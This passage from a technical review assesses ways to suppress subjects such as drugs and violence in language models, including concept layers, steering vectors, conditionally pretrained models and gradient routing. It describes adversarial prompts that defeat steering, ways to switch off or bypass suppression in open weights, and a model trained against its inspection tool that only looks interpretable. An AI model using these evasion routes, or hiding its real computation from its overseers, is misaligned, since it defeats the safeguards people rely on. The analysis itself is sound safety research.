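The other edit changes the logits directly:

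new logit = old logit − s × ReLU(a)

Here s is the strength of the suppression, and a is the token's alignment with the concept, measured as the dot product of the token's weights and the concept's direction. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so the suppression affects only tokens that point in the concept's direction.

Suppose a developer suppresses a heroin concept with s = 2. The alignments below are invented for illustration.

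| Token | Alignment a | Change with plain subtraction | Change with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| heroin | 2.0 | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| dose | 1.2 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| clinic | 0.6 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| breakpoint | −0.8 | +1.6 | 0 |

Without the gate, the logit for "breakpoint" would rise by 1.6 only because the word points away from the concept. Its probability relative to a word whose logit stayed the same would increase about fivefold. Madsen and colleagues found this problem with a concept for academic and commercial publishing, where plain subtraction promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints".

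The gate does not protect the medical words from suppression. Lowering the logit of "heroin" by 4.0 cuts its odds against an unaffected word to about 2% of their earlier value. The odds of "dose" fall to 9% and those of "clinic" to 30%. It would therefore be harder for the model to write an answer that tells someone where to get treatment, as well as one that explains how to inject the drug.

The penalties are also the same in every sentence, since the alignment depends only on the token and the concept. "Clinic" loses 1.2 even in a paragraph about eye surgery, and a word gets the same penalty in a warning as in an instruction. The gated rule is in effect a soft blocklist whose entries and weights come from training.

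Ismail and colleagues describe a more selective edit, in which the developer sets a concept's activation to zero. If the concept is already inactive, as a heroin concept should be in a paragraph about eye surgery, the edit changes nothing and "clinic" keeps its score. But a question about a heroin overdose would probably activate the concept just as a request for heroin would, so this edit doesn't distinguish between purposes either.

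### Tests of steering

The most systematic tests of Steerling-8B measure how well adding a concept steers its output. Nguyen steered the model toward 100 concepts, with 20 prompts for each, and had another language model score the text. The score for the concept's presence rose from 0.015 to 0.783, while the quality score fell from 1.633 to 1.371, or 84% of its original value.

In the technical report, Madsen and colleagues also compared steering with naming the concept in the prompt. They used 72 concepts and scored both presence and quality from 0 to 2. The last column gives the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low.

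| Condition | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after the main training run | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Concept named in the prompt, after the main training run | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, after the main training run | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after the steering practice | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering put more of the concept into the text, but prompting produced better text and a slightly higher combined score. The prompting result comes from the earlier version of the model, so the comparison with the final row is imperfect. Still, a developer who only wants to add a subject has little reason to use the concept layer. Suppression is a stronger reason to use it, because a user can often override an instruction to avoid a subject. Plant and Guo (2026) make this argument in *Introducing Clarity*, the launch post for Guide Labs' chat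 service.

Guide Labs mostly demonstrates suppression with single examples. Nguyen chose a prompt about a landlord who refuses to return a deposit and suppressed the concept of tenant-landlord law. Plant and Guo asked for a description of a computer scientist, got one that was strongly male, and made it gender neutral by suppressing a concept called "Person-Role Nouns". That name suggests words for people's roles in general rather than gender, so a user may have to guess which concept will have the desired effect.

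### The fall from 80% to 29%

The only published figures on harmful answers come from a test in March 2026. Guide Labs sampled harmful prompts from the dataset behind WildGuard, one of the guard models mentioned earlier, on topics including weapons and explosives, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation. Steerling-8B gave harmful answers to 80% of them without intervention and to 29% with concept control. The version tested had not been trained to follow or refuse instructions, which helps explain the high starting rate.

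Besides suppressing concepts in this test, Guide Labs recorded which concepts are active when the model writes "I cannot help with that" and copied this pattern into the model as it answered a harmful prompt. When the prompt asked for household materials for an explosive, the model wrote almost exactly that refusal. Copying a refusal is very different from turning down a concept of explosives, and the company gives no separate figure for suppression alone. It also doesn't say whether the suppression used the gated rule, which it described in detail only in August.

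The test included no harmless prompts, a serious gap because copying the activations of a refusal could turn almost any answer into a refusal. Without a false-refusal rate, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from recognising harm and how much from pushing every answer toward the same sentence. Anthropic, by contrast, measured how many ordinary conversations its classifiers blocked.

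Concept control did better than a Llama model of the same size that Guide Labs had tuned on 10,000 corrective examples. The claim that concept control can replace thousands of safety training examples is based on this comparison. But the comparison did not include the Llama model before tuning, so it can't separate the effect of the examples from differences between the two models. The result might also change with better examples. Guide Labs calls the test an initial evaluation and acknowledges that it has only begun to test the method's reliability.

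For violence, the result offers some support, since the categories included weapons and explosives. It does not show how the model would treat a war novel or a news report about a bombing. Guide Labs does not name drugs among the categories.

### Who decides when to suppress

Plant and Guo describe a steering button in Clarity, Guide Labs' chat service, that opens a search box where the user picks a concept and chooses whether to amplify or suppress it. A writer could use this to reduce the gore in a story, but because the user controls the setting, it is no safeguard against someone who wants instructions for an attack.

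A developer could leave suppression on for everyone, but the vocabulary penalty would then also affect answers to pharmacists and people asking about an overdose. Switching suppression on only for harmful requests would require a prompt classifier, which would bring the problems with false positives described in the previous section.

The concept layer might serve as that classifier. Guide Labs reports a score of 96.2% for detecting known concepts in text, meaning that, given one passage with a concept and one without, the model ranks the right one higher 96.2% of the time. The score doesn't show how many harmless requests a given threshold would flag, and detecting that a request concerns heroin is easier than detecting that its author wants to make some. Used this way, the layer would work much like Anthropic's probe, which also reads hidden states, but it would trigger suppression instead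 of blocking.

Guide Labs has released the weights of Steerling-8B, and anyone who downloads them can leave suppression off. The download includes the component used for suppression, but the restriction itself is a setting in the program that runs the model. Output filters have the same weakness. Nguyen calls concept suppression "unlearning at inference time", but it leaves the weights unchanged, so turning it off brings the knowledge back without retraining.

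### What the concept layer costs

Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks. Six similar open models, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, average 57.8%, and the best, OLMo 2, scores 67.3%. Madsen and colleagues put Steerling-8B within about 10% of the six-model average. The gap is wider after training to follow instructions, when Steerling-8B averages 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks, compared with 45.4% for five comparable models.

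Much of this gap may come from the smaller training budget, so comparing similar models with and without the concept layer is more informative. Guide Labs trained families of smaller models of both kinds, and Ismail and colleagues found that the two kinds had nearly the same benchmark scores, especially among the larger of these models. The layer makes up about 4% of the weights in a model the size of Steerling-8B and would make up a smaller share of a larger model.

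All these scores come from the model with nothing suppressed. They show that including the layer lowers performance only slightly, but they don't measure the effect of suppressing a concept. Guide Labs has not published a test of that, which could involve suppressing a heroin concept and then giving the model questions about anaesthesia, addiction treatment and crime fiction.

### Copied text and similar text

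Guide Labs has also published no measurement of copying. Its steering tests score whether a concept is present and its safety test counts harmful answers, so neither measures whether suppression makes the model less likely to reproduce a page of a novel. There is little reason to expect a large effect, because the concepts are mostly subjects and copyright protects a text's wording.

For copyright, the company offers the search for similar training documents described earlier, which it calls training-data attribution. The program averages the hidden states for each passage into one list of numbers. A small network converts this list into the format used by an index of the 11 billion training passages, and the program returns the passages with the most similar lists.

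Madsen and colleagues say that this search finds similar passages, not the causes of the model's output. A training passage may rank first because it discusses the same subject, even if the model would have written the same words without it. The true source of a copied sentence may rank lower than a good summary of the same events. They report that the index finds the right passage among its top ten results 96.8% of the time, but each query in that test was a passage already in the index. The result shows that compressing the index loses little, but it does not measure how often the search finds the source of text the model has copied.

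Searching for exact matches between a model's output and its training text would suit copyright better. Madsen and colleagues mention OLMoTrace, a tool that does this. Such a search would miss a close paraphrase that Guide Labs' method might catch, so a rights holder could reasonably want both.

### Knowledge outside the named concepts

A concept's activation may carry information that its name doesn't cover, which researchers call concept leakage. In an example from the technical report, a "sports" concept also carries information about gender, so suppressing it could change what the model writes about women for no visible reason. The opposite problem, which matters more for safety, is that knowledge about a drug may pass through the unknown concepts or the residual, where turning down the drug's named concept doesn't affect it.

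Suppose a known heroin concept adds 1.5 to the logit of "heroin", the unknown concepts add 2.0 and the residual adds 0.4. Setting the known concept to zero lowers the total from 3.9 to 2.4, and "heroin" may still be the most likely word. The gated rule is less vulnerable to this problem because it lowers the final logit, regardless of which parts contributed to it. But it works only on tokens aligned with the named concept. If the unknown concepts lead the model to write "the brown powder" instead, the rule may not lower the logits of those words.

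Guide Labs answers that most of the prediction passes through concepts. In the finished base model, known and unknown concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to the prediction, and the residual accounts for the rest. The concepts' share rises to 89.3% after training to follow instructions. However, it combines known concepts, which have names from Atlas, with unknown concepts, which don't. For example, if the known concepts contributed 1 unit, the unknown concepts 7 and the residual 1, the share would be 89%, even though only one ninth of the total came from concepts with Atlas names.

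A developer can try to name the unknown concepts after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes concepts for British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. These are real patterns, and a developer who found an unknown concept for drug slang could suppress it too. But this requires searching a trained model for concepts and interpreting them, the kind of work that built-in concepts were supposed to make unnecessary in Adebayo's argument.

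Guide Labs also relies on its training methods to limit leakage. The independence loss discourages the known and unknown parts from carrying the same information. The researchers also use dropout, randomly removing some of the residual during training so that the model learns to manage without it. They raised the dropout rate from 10% to 30% in the later stage of training and added a penalty on correlation between the residual and the known concepts. When they removed the residual entirely from the trained model, scores on several benchmarks fell only slightly.

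These measures are sensible, but leakage is still possible. The independence loss detects only linear correlation, in which one quantity tends to rise or fall in proportion to another. Madsen and colleagues argue that this is the right kind to penalise because the logits are a linear sum of the parts. Yet two uncorrelated parts can both contain knowledge about the same drug, for example if one supplies its name and the other the steps for making it. The loss was also worse after instruction training (2.86) than in the finished base model (1.55), and Clarity uses an instruction-trained version.

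The company's remaining reply is that separation improves as models grow. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that all four of its measures of interpretability improve with more computation, and that Steerling-8B separated known and unknown concepts better than the team had predicted from smaller models. That prediction, based on total computation alone, was an independence loss of 2.16, and the actual figure was 1.55 (lower is better). A second calculation in the technical report treats model size and training data separately, and fits the smaller models more closely. It predicted 0.62, so by that standard Steerling-8B did worse than predicted. The general trend may well be real, but how far it would continue at larger sizes is uncertain.

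### Whether the labels govern the output

Soon after the release, a user of the forum LessWrong, simulus, raised a different objection in *simulus shortform*, arguing that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The post called this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model against the tool that people use to inspect it. A model trained this way may learn to pass the tool's checks while basing its decisions on computation the tool doesn't inspect.

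Steerling-8B's known concepts affect what it writes. A known concept's contribution is one of the terms that make up each logit, so changing the concept's activation changes the logits by a calculable amount. In the steering tests, adding a concept's direction usually brought its subject into the text.

It is harder to establish whether the concepts have the effects their names suggest. Madsen and colleagues had a language model rate how well the tokens that each concept promotes most strongly match the concept's name. The average was 3.77 out of 5, and it was already 3.73 before the team began rewarding Steerling-8B for writing a concept's typical words, so the match is not just a product of that reward. But the average falls between "partially" and "mostly" representing the concept, which means that many concepts also strongly promote unrelated words. Suppressing such a concept would penalise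 those words too.

The concept layer's position also limits what it can control. It comes after all 32 ordinary layers, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand what happens in those layers. When the model answers a question about making a drug, the ordinary layers may have worked out the next step before the hidden state reaches the named concepts. The negative push does reach some of the ordinary layers, but no published test shows whether it disrupts the model's knowledge or only the words that usually go with it.

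## Steering ordinary models, and MANCELLE-3B, a model trained to be steered

Steerling-8B learns a direction for each named concept during training. A developer can also find a direction in a finished model that nobody built for steering, and researchers call the result a steering vector. The developer needs access to the model's weights and two sets of texts, one with the subject and one without. The model processes both sets, and the developer averages the hidden states for each set at a chosen layer and takes the difference:

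v = average hidden state with the subject − average hidden state without it

While the model writes, the program subtracts αv from each hidden state at that layer to push the text away from the subject, or adds αv to push it toward the subject. The number α sets the strength.

Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but three are enough for an example. Suppose violent texts average (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) and non-violent ones (0.5, 0.5, 0.8). The steering vector is the difference, (1.5, 0, 0.2). With α = 1, subtracting it changes a hidden state of (1.8, 0.3, 0.9) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7), which is much closer to the non-violent average.

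Ideally, the two sets differ only in subject. If the violent texts are news reports and the others are recipes, v also contains the difference between journalism and recipe writing. Subtracting v would then make the model write less like a journalist, whether or not the topic was violent.

### Safety steering by category

In *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models*, Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) made a separate vector for each kind of harm. One of their sources, CatQA, has 50 harmful questions in each of 11 categories. For comparison, they had GPT-4 make each question harmless with as few changes as possible. A question about exploiting self-checkout machines to steal became one about understanding the machines' weaknesses to prevent theft. They also tried comparing the harmful questions with ordinary instructions on many subjects, which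 required no rewriting.

They tested two small models. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was safe, and another model scored its quality, typically from 0 to 4. The table gives their best results for the category "Hate, harassment and violence".

| Model and harmless texts used | Unsafe answers | Helpfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, rewritten questions | 80% → 65% | 0.66 → 0.28 | 2.21 → 2.12 |
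| Llama 2 7B, ordinary instructions | 80% → 0% | 0.66 → 0.73 | 2.29 → 1.97 |
| Llama 3 8B, rewritten questions | 92.5% → 0% | 0.96 → 0.52 | 2.97 → 1.87 |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary instructions | 92.5% → 0% | 1.01 → 1.22 | 2.95 → 2.73 |

Some of the fall to 0% in three of the four tests may come from Llama 2 losing its ability to write, since a model that writes nonsense also gives no unsafe answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues print four sample answers from Llama 2 steered with ordinary instructions, and three are strings of disconnected words such as "the" and "of". Llama 3's result with ordinary instructions is more convincing because its coherence fell only slightly.

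The category is also a weak test of violence, because its sample questions are about hateful memes, fake news stories and graffiti. A separate category, "Physical harm", includes questions about inciting attacks and encouraging self-harm. In that category, the share of unsafe answers from Llama 3 fell from 80% to 0% with either kind of vector, but helpfulness fell too.

The researchers report no result for drugs. Their other source, BeaverTails, has more than 18,000 examples in a category that combines drug abuse, weapons and banned substances, and nearly 89,000 on violence. Because of limited resources, they tested only three of its 14 categories: child abuse, hate speech, and terrorism and organised crime. Even if they had tested the drug category, its vector would have mixed drugs with weapons.

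The best results on BeaverTails came from a refinement that sorted the hidden states by whether the model's answer to each prompt was unsafe, as judged by GPT-4. Harmful questions that the model had already refused therefore did not count as examples of harm. For terrorism and organised crime, Llama 3's unsafe answers fell from 85% to 7%, while helpfulness rose from 0.48 to 1.79 and coherence rose slightly.

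A year later, several of the same researchers wrote in *SafeSteer* (Ghosh, Ziser and colleagues, 2025) that the earlier work had made text safer but reduced its quality. They made new vectors from a chat model that had already had safety training, using only the pairs of texts whose hidden states differed most. On that model, steering raised helpfulness from 3.29 to 3.46 for prompts about hate speech and lowered it from 3.30 to 3.03 for prompts about terrorism and organised crime.

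Ghosh and colleagues wanted the model to stay on the subject instead of refusing. For example, a character in a crime game has to discuss crime, and refusing would spoil the game. When asked for the easiest way to win a fight, the unsteered model suggested killing the opponent, while the steered one recommended fighting fair. Steering is closer to what a novelist needs than a filter that blocks the scene. But the steered model still gave many unsafe answers in some categories, and Ghosh and colleagues concluded that the method isn't good enough to be a product's only content filter.

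Both studies tested prompts from harmful categories, so they don't show how a violence vector changes a history lesson. The researchers knew each prompt's category and applied the matching vector. A deployed system would have to leave every vector on or use a classifier to choose one, as with Steerling-8B.

### Broad subjects and exact words

An alternative to steering a model is simply telling it what to do in the prompt. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called AxBench to compare these and other methods on two models from Google's Gemma 2 family. Prompting controlled the models' output better than every other method, and finetuning, which means training the model further, came second.

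Part of the reason may be that steering vectors are better at broad targets than narrow ones. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a benchmark called SteerEval, which covers personality, sentiment and features of language, each at three levels of detail. A model scored how well the answers expressed the target, followed the instruction and read as fluent text, and the researchers combined the three scores into a harmonic mean from 0 to 4. These are the results for personality on Gemma 2 9B, where "trained vector" means one that a program learned from pairs of good and bad answers.

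| Level of detail | Example of a target | Prompt | Difference of averages | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to express | Autonomy | 2.99 | 3.10 | 3.04 |
| How to express it | Describing decisions as self-made | 3.21 | 3.10 | 3.48 |
| Which words to use | Including "self-authored" | 3.17 | 0.05 | 2.12 |

Steering worked as well as prompting at the broadest level, but when the target was a particular word, the simple vector almost never produced it. Xu and colleagues also found that stronger steering usually put more of the concept into the text but eventually made the text less fluent and the model worse at following instructions, so moderate strengths gave the best combined scores.

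SteerEval includes no safety-critical subjects, and it tests whether a model can be made to express something, which may be easier or harder than making it avoid something. Its results tentatively suggest that steering is better suited to restricting violence in general than one step in making a particular drug. They are least promising for copyright, because stopping a model from reproducing a page requires control over exact words, and the simple vectors failed at that.

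A developer may not need to construct a vector. A neuron is a small unit inside a model that adds a fixed list of numbers to the hidden state, scaled by how active the neuron is. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used these lists from open-weight models as steering vectors. The lists steered the models about as well as vectors trained for the purpose. The study, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, also found that most of the unlearning methods it tested seemed to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

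The same neurons were less good at recognising harmful text. They usually did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained classifier is therefore probably better for selecting which requests should trigger suppression, even if a neuron does the suppressing.

Neurons can also have mixed meanings, though perhaps less often than researchers had assumed. In the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But a neuron can still have unrelated uses on different occasions. For example, one neuron in a Llama model promotes the name "John" in text about the Gospels and also in text about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords. Turning it down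 to hinder hackers would also affect answers about the Bible.

### How MANCELLE-3B learns to follow a signal

Ordinary models are not trained to respond to steering. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) built MANCELLE-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters that learned to respond to steering from the start of training.

Their argument begins with the fact that a model takes its instructions and all other text through the same channel. Suppose the training text comes from two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit, and call the source f. An ordinary model has to guess the source from the text so far, so its prediction is a weighted average:

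p(word | text) = Σ p(word | text, f) × p(f | text), summed over both sources

If the text looks 90% likely to be from Reddit and 10% likely to be from Wikipedia, and an insult has a probability of 0.2 on Reddit and 0.01 on Wikipedia, the model gives the insult a probability of 0.181. Whoever writes the prompt can change the 90%. If the developer instead tells the model through a separate channel that the source is Wikipedia, the probability is 0.01, and p(f | text) no longer affects it.

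MANCELLE-3B has 844 such signals, which Castillo and colleagues call units. They made the units with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They started with 65,536 features, discarded those that were unclear or had an unsuitable frequency, and merged similar ones. They then divided the training documents into segments and recorded which units were active in each.

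During training, the model receives hints about each segment before predicting its words. Some hints name units that the segment contains, and others name units that it lacks. The hints add information that the earlier text doesn't provide, so a model that uses them predicts better. Castillo and colleagues also spliced the training text so that the preceding words were less helpful for prediction, which made the hints more useful. They call the approach conditional pretraining.

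MANCELLE-3B has a separate encoder that processes the hints. The part of the model that writes can read from the encoder but can't change it. MANCELLE-3B is therefore an architectural control in much the same sense as Steerling-8B, because it has a part that can carry an instruction to leave a subject out.

When the model is in use, the next segment hasn't been written yet, so the model predicts the units from what it has already written. To steer it, the developer blends these predictions with a target signal. The developer can calculate the target from example texts, as with a steering vector, or write a one-sentence description. A small network then translates the description into units, and it can do this even for a concept it wasn't trained on.

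### MANCELLE-3B against steering vectors and finetuning

Castillo and colleagues tested the model on 100 concepts from AxBench, with 10 instructions for each, at 12 steering strengths. A language model scored every answer from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently.

The closest comparison is with Pythia 2.8B, an older open model of similar size. On Pythia, the researchers tried prompting, two kinds of steering vector, and LoRA, which finetunes a small set of extra weights for each concept. MANCELLE-3B expressed the concepts more strongly than Pythia did with any of these four methods. A difference-of-averages vector came close only at strengths that ruined the text. But when the researchers trained Pythia on examples of following a steering instruction in its prompt, it expressed the concepts more strongly than MANCELLE-3B. Prompting two stronger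 modern models, Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B, was about as effective as steering MANCELLE-3B and gave better answers.

MANCELLE-3B had a bigger advantage under attack. The researchers steered each model toward a concept, then let automated attackers add text to the prompt to make the model drop it. Against one attacker, MANCELLE-3B kept 88% to 92% of its concept score, depending on how the developer had set the signal. Steered by prompting, Qwen2.5-3B kept 26% and SmolLM3-3B kept 19%. The specially trained Pythia kept 85%, so training a model to follow a signal seems to provide much of the benefit even without a separate channel. Pythia did worse against an attacker that learned from repeated attempts, which defeated its steering for 21 of 47 concepts, compared with 2 of 37 or 1 of 33 for MANCELLE-3B.

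These models also differ in their training data and design. Castillo and colleagues therefore trained a smaller steerable version, with about 400 million parameters, and an ordinary model of nearly the same size on the same data. After the attacks, the steerable version scored 1.25 to 1.50 for the concept, while the best method on the ordinary model scored at most 0.83. This is the best evidence that the separate channel itself makes a difference.

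In the test, the developer's signal added a subject and the attacker tried to remove it. A developer who wants to block drug recipes needs the reverse, a control that removes a subject even when an attacker tries to bring it back. This may be easier for the attacker, who needs only one successful answer, whereas the researchers measured average scores. MANCELLE-3B learns from hints about absent units, so suppression is closer to its training than it was for Steerling-8B, whose rewards covered only adding concepts. It is unknown whether MANCELLE-3B's suppression would hold against someone determined to get a recipe.

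The channel also offers little protection against someone who has the weights. Directly editing the hidden states weakened MANCELLE-3B's steering about as much as it did steering in ordinary models. Castillo and colleagues add that a prompt might manipulate the units the model predicts for itself, though they expect this to require access to the weights.

The model scores slightly lower than Pythia on most general tests, for example 35.0% against 38.6% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many fields. Castillo and colleagues attribute this to training the model on the same data nearly ten times. Labelling the data took 5% to 10% of the computing budget, and they estimate that labelling enough text to avoid repetition would take about half as much computation as the training run. The model's vocabulary of 844 units is also much coarser than Steerling-8B's 33,732 named concepts. A target can combine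 units, but a single drug is unlikely to have its own unit.

### Parity bottleneck layers

MANCELLE-3B receives its signals from outside, and Steerling-8B places its concepts after the ordinary layers. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, put the restriction inside every layer. Before each layer's main calculation, their model must rewrite the hidden state as a combination of a few features chosen from a very large set. The calculation can't use anything those features don't capture, so less knowledge can pass through the model unlabelled.

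Storing so many directions for every layer would take too much memory, so the model computes each one as needed. Every feature has a number, written in binary. For each entry in the direction, the model counts the ones among a chosen subset of the binary digits. The entry is positive if the count is even and negative if it is odd. Any two directions are guaranteed to overlap very little. On a scale where 1 means identical, the limit is 2/√d + 1/d, where d is the length of the hidden state. In the larger of the team's models, d is 2,048 and the limit is about 0.045.

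Mack and colleagues report that steering with these features works at least as well as steering an ordinary model with a sparse autoencoder. Their 100 test concepts include war, which is closer to violence than most concepts tested in this line of research, but a war feature covers the history of the Somme as well as instructions for an ambush. The features also have no names until someone interprets them. Training a model of this kind with 1.3 billion parameters takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as training an ordinary model to similar ability, which seems to be a far larger increase than Steerling-8B's concept layer requires.

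### Suppressing violence and drugs together

Most of these tests steer one concept at a time, but a real product would need to restrict several. The obvious approach is to subtract a violence vector v and a drug vector d together:

new h = h − αv − βd

Some of the difficulty arises because violence and drugs often appear in the same texts, so their vectors probably overlap. Suppose each vector has length 1, their overlap v · d is 0.4, and the developer has found that a strength of 3 works well for each alone. Subtracting both moves the hidden state by 3 + 3 × 0.4 = 4.2 along the violence direction, 40% more than the developer intended. The combined edit has a length of √25.2, or about 5.0, and larger edits tend to damage the text. If the overlap were limited to 0.045, as in the parity design, and each subject used a single feature, the movement would be only 3.14.

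The developer can correct for overlap by adjusting the strengths. A more serious problem is that the model may not respond to the sum of two vectors as it does to each separately. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, shows two ways this can happen. He trained one vector that steers a model toward four different tasks, depending on which of four strengths he applies. He also trained two vectors that each steer toward a different task, but whose sum steers toward an unrelated third task.

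This undermines two common assumptions: that a larger multiple of a vector gives more of the same concept, and that adding vectors combines their concepts. Both hold for the logits when the edit is to the last hidden state, but most steering vectors act on earlier layers, where the effect is harder to predict.

Hewitt searched for vectors with these strange properties, so his result doesn't show how often ordinary vectors have them. A vector averaged over thousands of texts about violence may well behave more predictably. He considers this objection but argues that such averages are no more natural than trained vectors, and that anyone who disagrees should define "natural". He also accepts that some directions may be linear. He advises testing interventions thoroughly instead of trusting the geometry, which is sound advice even if his vectors are rare.

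For violence and drugs, that means testing the two together at the strengths the product will use, even if each works well alone. The work grows quickly with more subjects. BeaverTails has 14 categories of harm, and switching each one on or off gives 16,384 combinations, even before varying the strengths. MANCELLE-3B may handle combinations better, since its usual input marks about a dozen units as present and a dozen as absent. Marking both violence and drugs as absent would be a fairly normal input, but the published tests don't include that case.

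Output filters avoid this problem because they don't change the model's computation. If a violence classifier and a drug classifier each wrongly block 0.5% of harmless answers, together they wrongly block at most 1%, and neither makes the other less accurate.

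## GRAM and SGTM, which store a subject in removable parts of the model

Steering leaves knowledge of a subject in the model's weights, and anyone who runs the model can turn the steering off. Deleting that knowledge would be a stronger restriction, but in an ordinary model the weights that hold knowledge of virology also serve other subjects. Two architectural controls, SGTM (Selective GradienT Masking, December 2025) and GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules, July 2026), reserve some weights for a subject during training, so that the developer can delete those weights later and keep the rest. Their tests mostly covered biology, virology and other technical fields, and never drugs.

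### Gradient routing

Both methods build on an idea that Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024). In ordinary training, the program has the model predict a token, measures the loss and calculates a gradient for every weight. The gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The program then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient routing adds a mask, which in its simplest form works like this:

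new weight = old weight − η × m × g

Here g is the gradient, η is the step size and m is the mask, which is 1 if this text may change the weight and 0 if not. With a gradient of 2 and a step size of 0.01, a weight of 0.50 falls to 0.48 when the mask is 1 and stays at 0.50 when it is 0. The developer sets the mask according to the subject of the text, and so chooses where in the model that subject is stored.

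In one demonstration, Cloud and colleagues routed a single word, "California", to one entry in the hidden state of a small language model. After training, that entry was most closely tied to "California", but also to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. Routing one word can therefore store related words in the same place. This helps a developer who can't label every harmful document, but it may be a problem for one who wants to remove a narrow subject and keep related ones.

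### How SGTM trains and deletes

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. In their main test, on biology, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads (which bring in information from earlier positions in the text) and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. All other weights are for general use. A classifier sorts the training text into three groups, and training treats each group differently.

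| Training text | Reserved weights during prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | In use | Reserved only |
| Unlabelled | In use | All |
| Labelled as ordinary | Set to zero | General only |

For biology text, the whole model makes the prediction, so it can use its general knowledge of English. The program calculates every gradient as usual, then discards those for the general weights. Cloud and colleagues' original version blocked gradients earlier, as they passed back through the layers, which also distorted the updates to the remaining weights. When Shilov and colleagues tried that version on the same task, it used computation much less efficiently.

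When the model trains on text confidently labelled as ordinary, the reserved weights are temporarily set to zero, so the general weights must predict the text without them. This prepares the model for the deletion. Text whose subject is uncertain stays unlabelled and trains the whole model in the normal way. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

### Why mislabelled text tends to settle in the reserved weights

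Another approach is to filter biology documents out of the training data, but no classifier finds them all. An article about a botanist may explain photosynthesis but be labeled "biography", and a model trained on the filtered data will still learn photosynthesis from it.

Under gradient routing, much of what the model learns from such an article ends up in the reserved weights anyway. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. They attribute it to features that the labelled text has already built in the reserved weights, which are useful for predicting biology. When an unlabelled article mentions photosynthesis, those features make the prediction more accurate. The remaining error is smaller, so there is less pressure on the general weights to store the same facts.

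Shilov and colleagues measured the effect in a model with 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the subject to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. In effect, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the general weights. With filtering, the figure is 100% by definition. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though all of these models are tiny by current standards.

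They also checked which weights the unlabelled text changed. Spanish text mostly changed the reserved weights, as the explanation predicts. However, the general weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so update size can't be the whole explanation. DEMix, an older design in which only one module per layer is active at a time, provides better support. Cloud and colleagues found no absorption there, presumably because the module for the unwanted subject isn't used to predict unlabelled text.

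The forum post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* adds that the reserved part must be large enough to hold the subject, or the model will have to store the rest elsewhere. A developer therefore has to estimate before training begins how much there is to know about the subject.

### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

In their main experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's topic classifier labeled the articles, and biology made up 3.7% of the text. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

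The table shows how much less computation an ordinary model would need to match each of these models. A higher figure means a weaker model, which is the goal in biology but a drawback in every other subject.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

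Elsewhere the paper gives a figure of 6% for general knowledge, so SGTM slows general learning by about one-twentieth. The filters have negative figures because the researchers replaced the deleted articles with more text on other subjects. SGTM's lead on biology is small, since even the weak filter removed nearly all of the biology. SGTM's best result is that it removed more biology than the strict filter and did much less damage to medicine and chemistry, though 38% is still a large loss in the subjects closest to biology.

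The clearest result came from the relearning test, in which the researchers trained each model further on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as a model from which biology had never been removed. For comparison, they used RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's hidden states for the unwanted subject.

| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn the subject |
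|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

Relearning biology after SGTM took about two thirds as much biology text as the original training data contained (about 137 million tokens), compared with less than a tenth after RMU. SGTM's resistance might come partly from the model being slightly worse in general, so the researchers repeated the test with filtered models that they had stopped training early, at the same level of general knowledge. The SGTM model then took about as long to relearn biology as the model trained with the weak filter. The SGTM model's biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that SGTM had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

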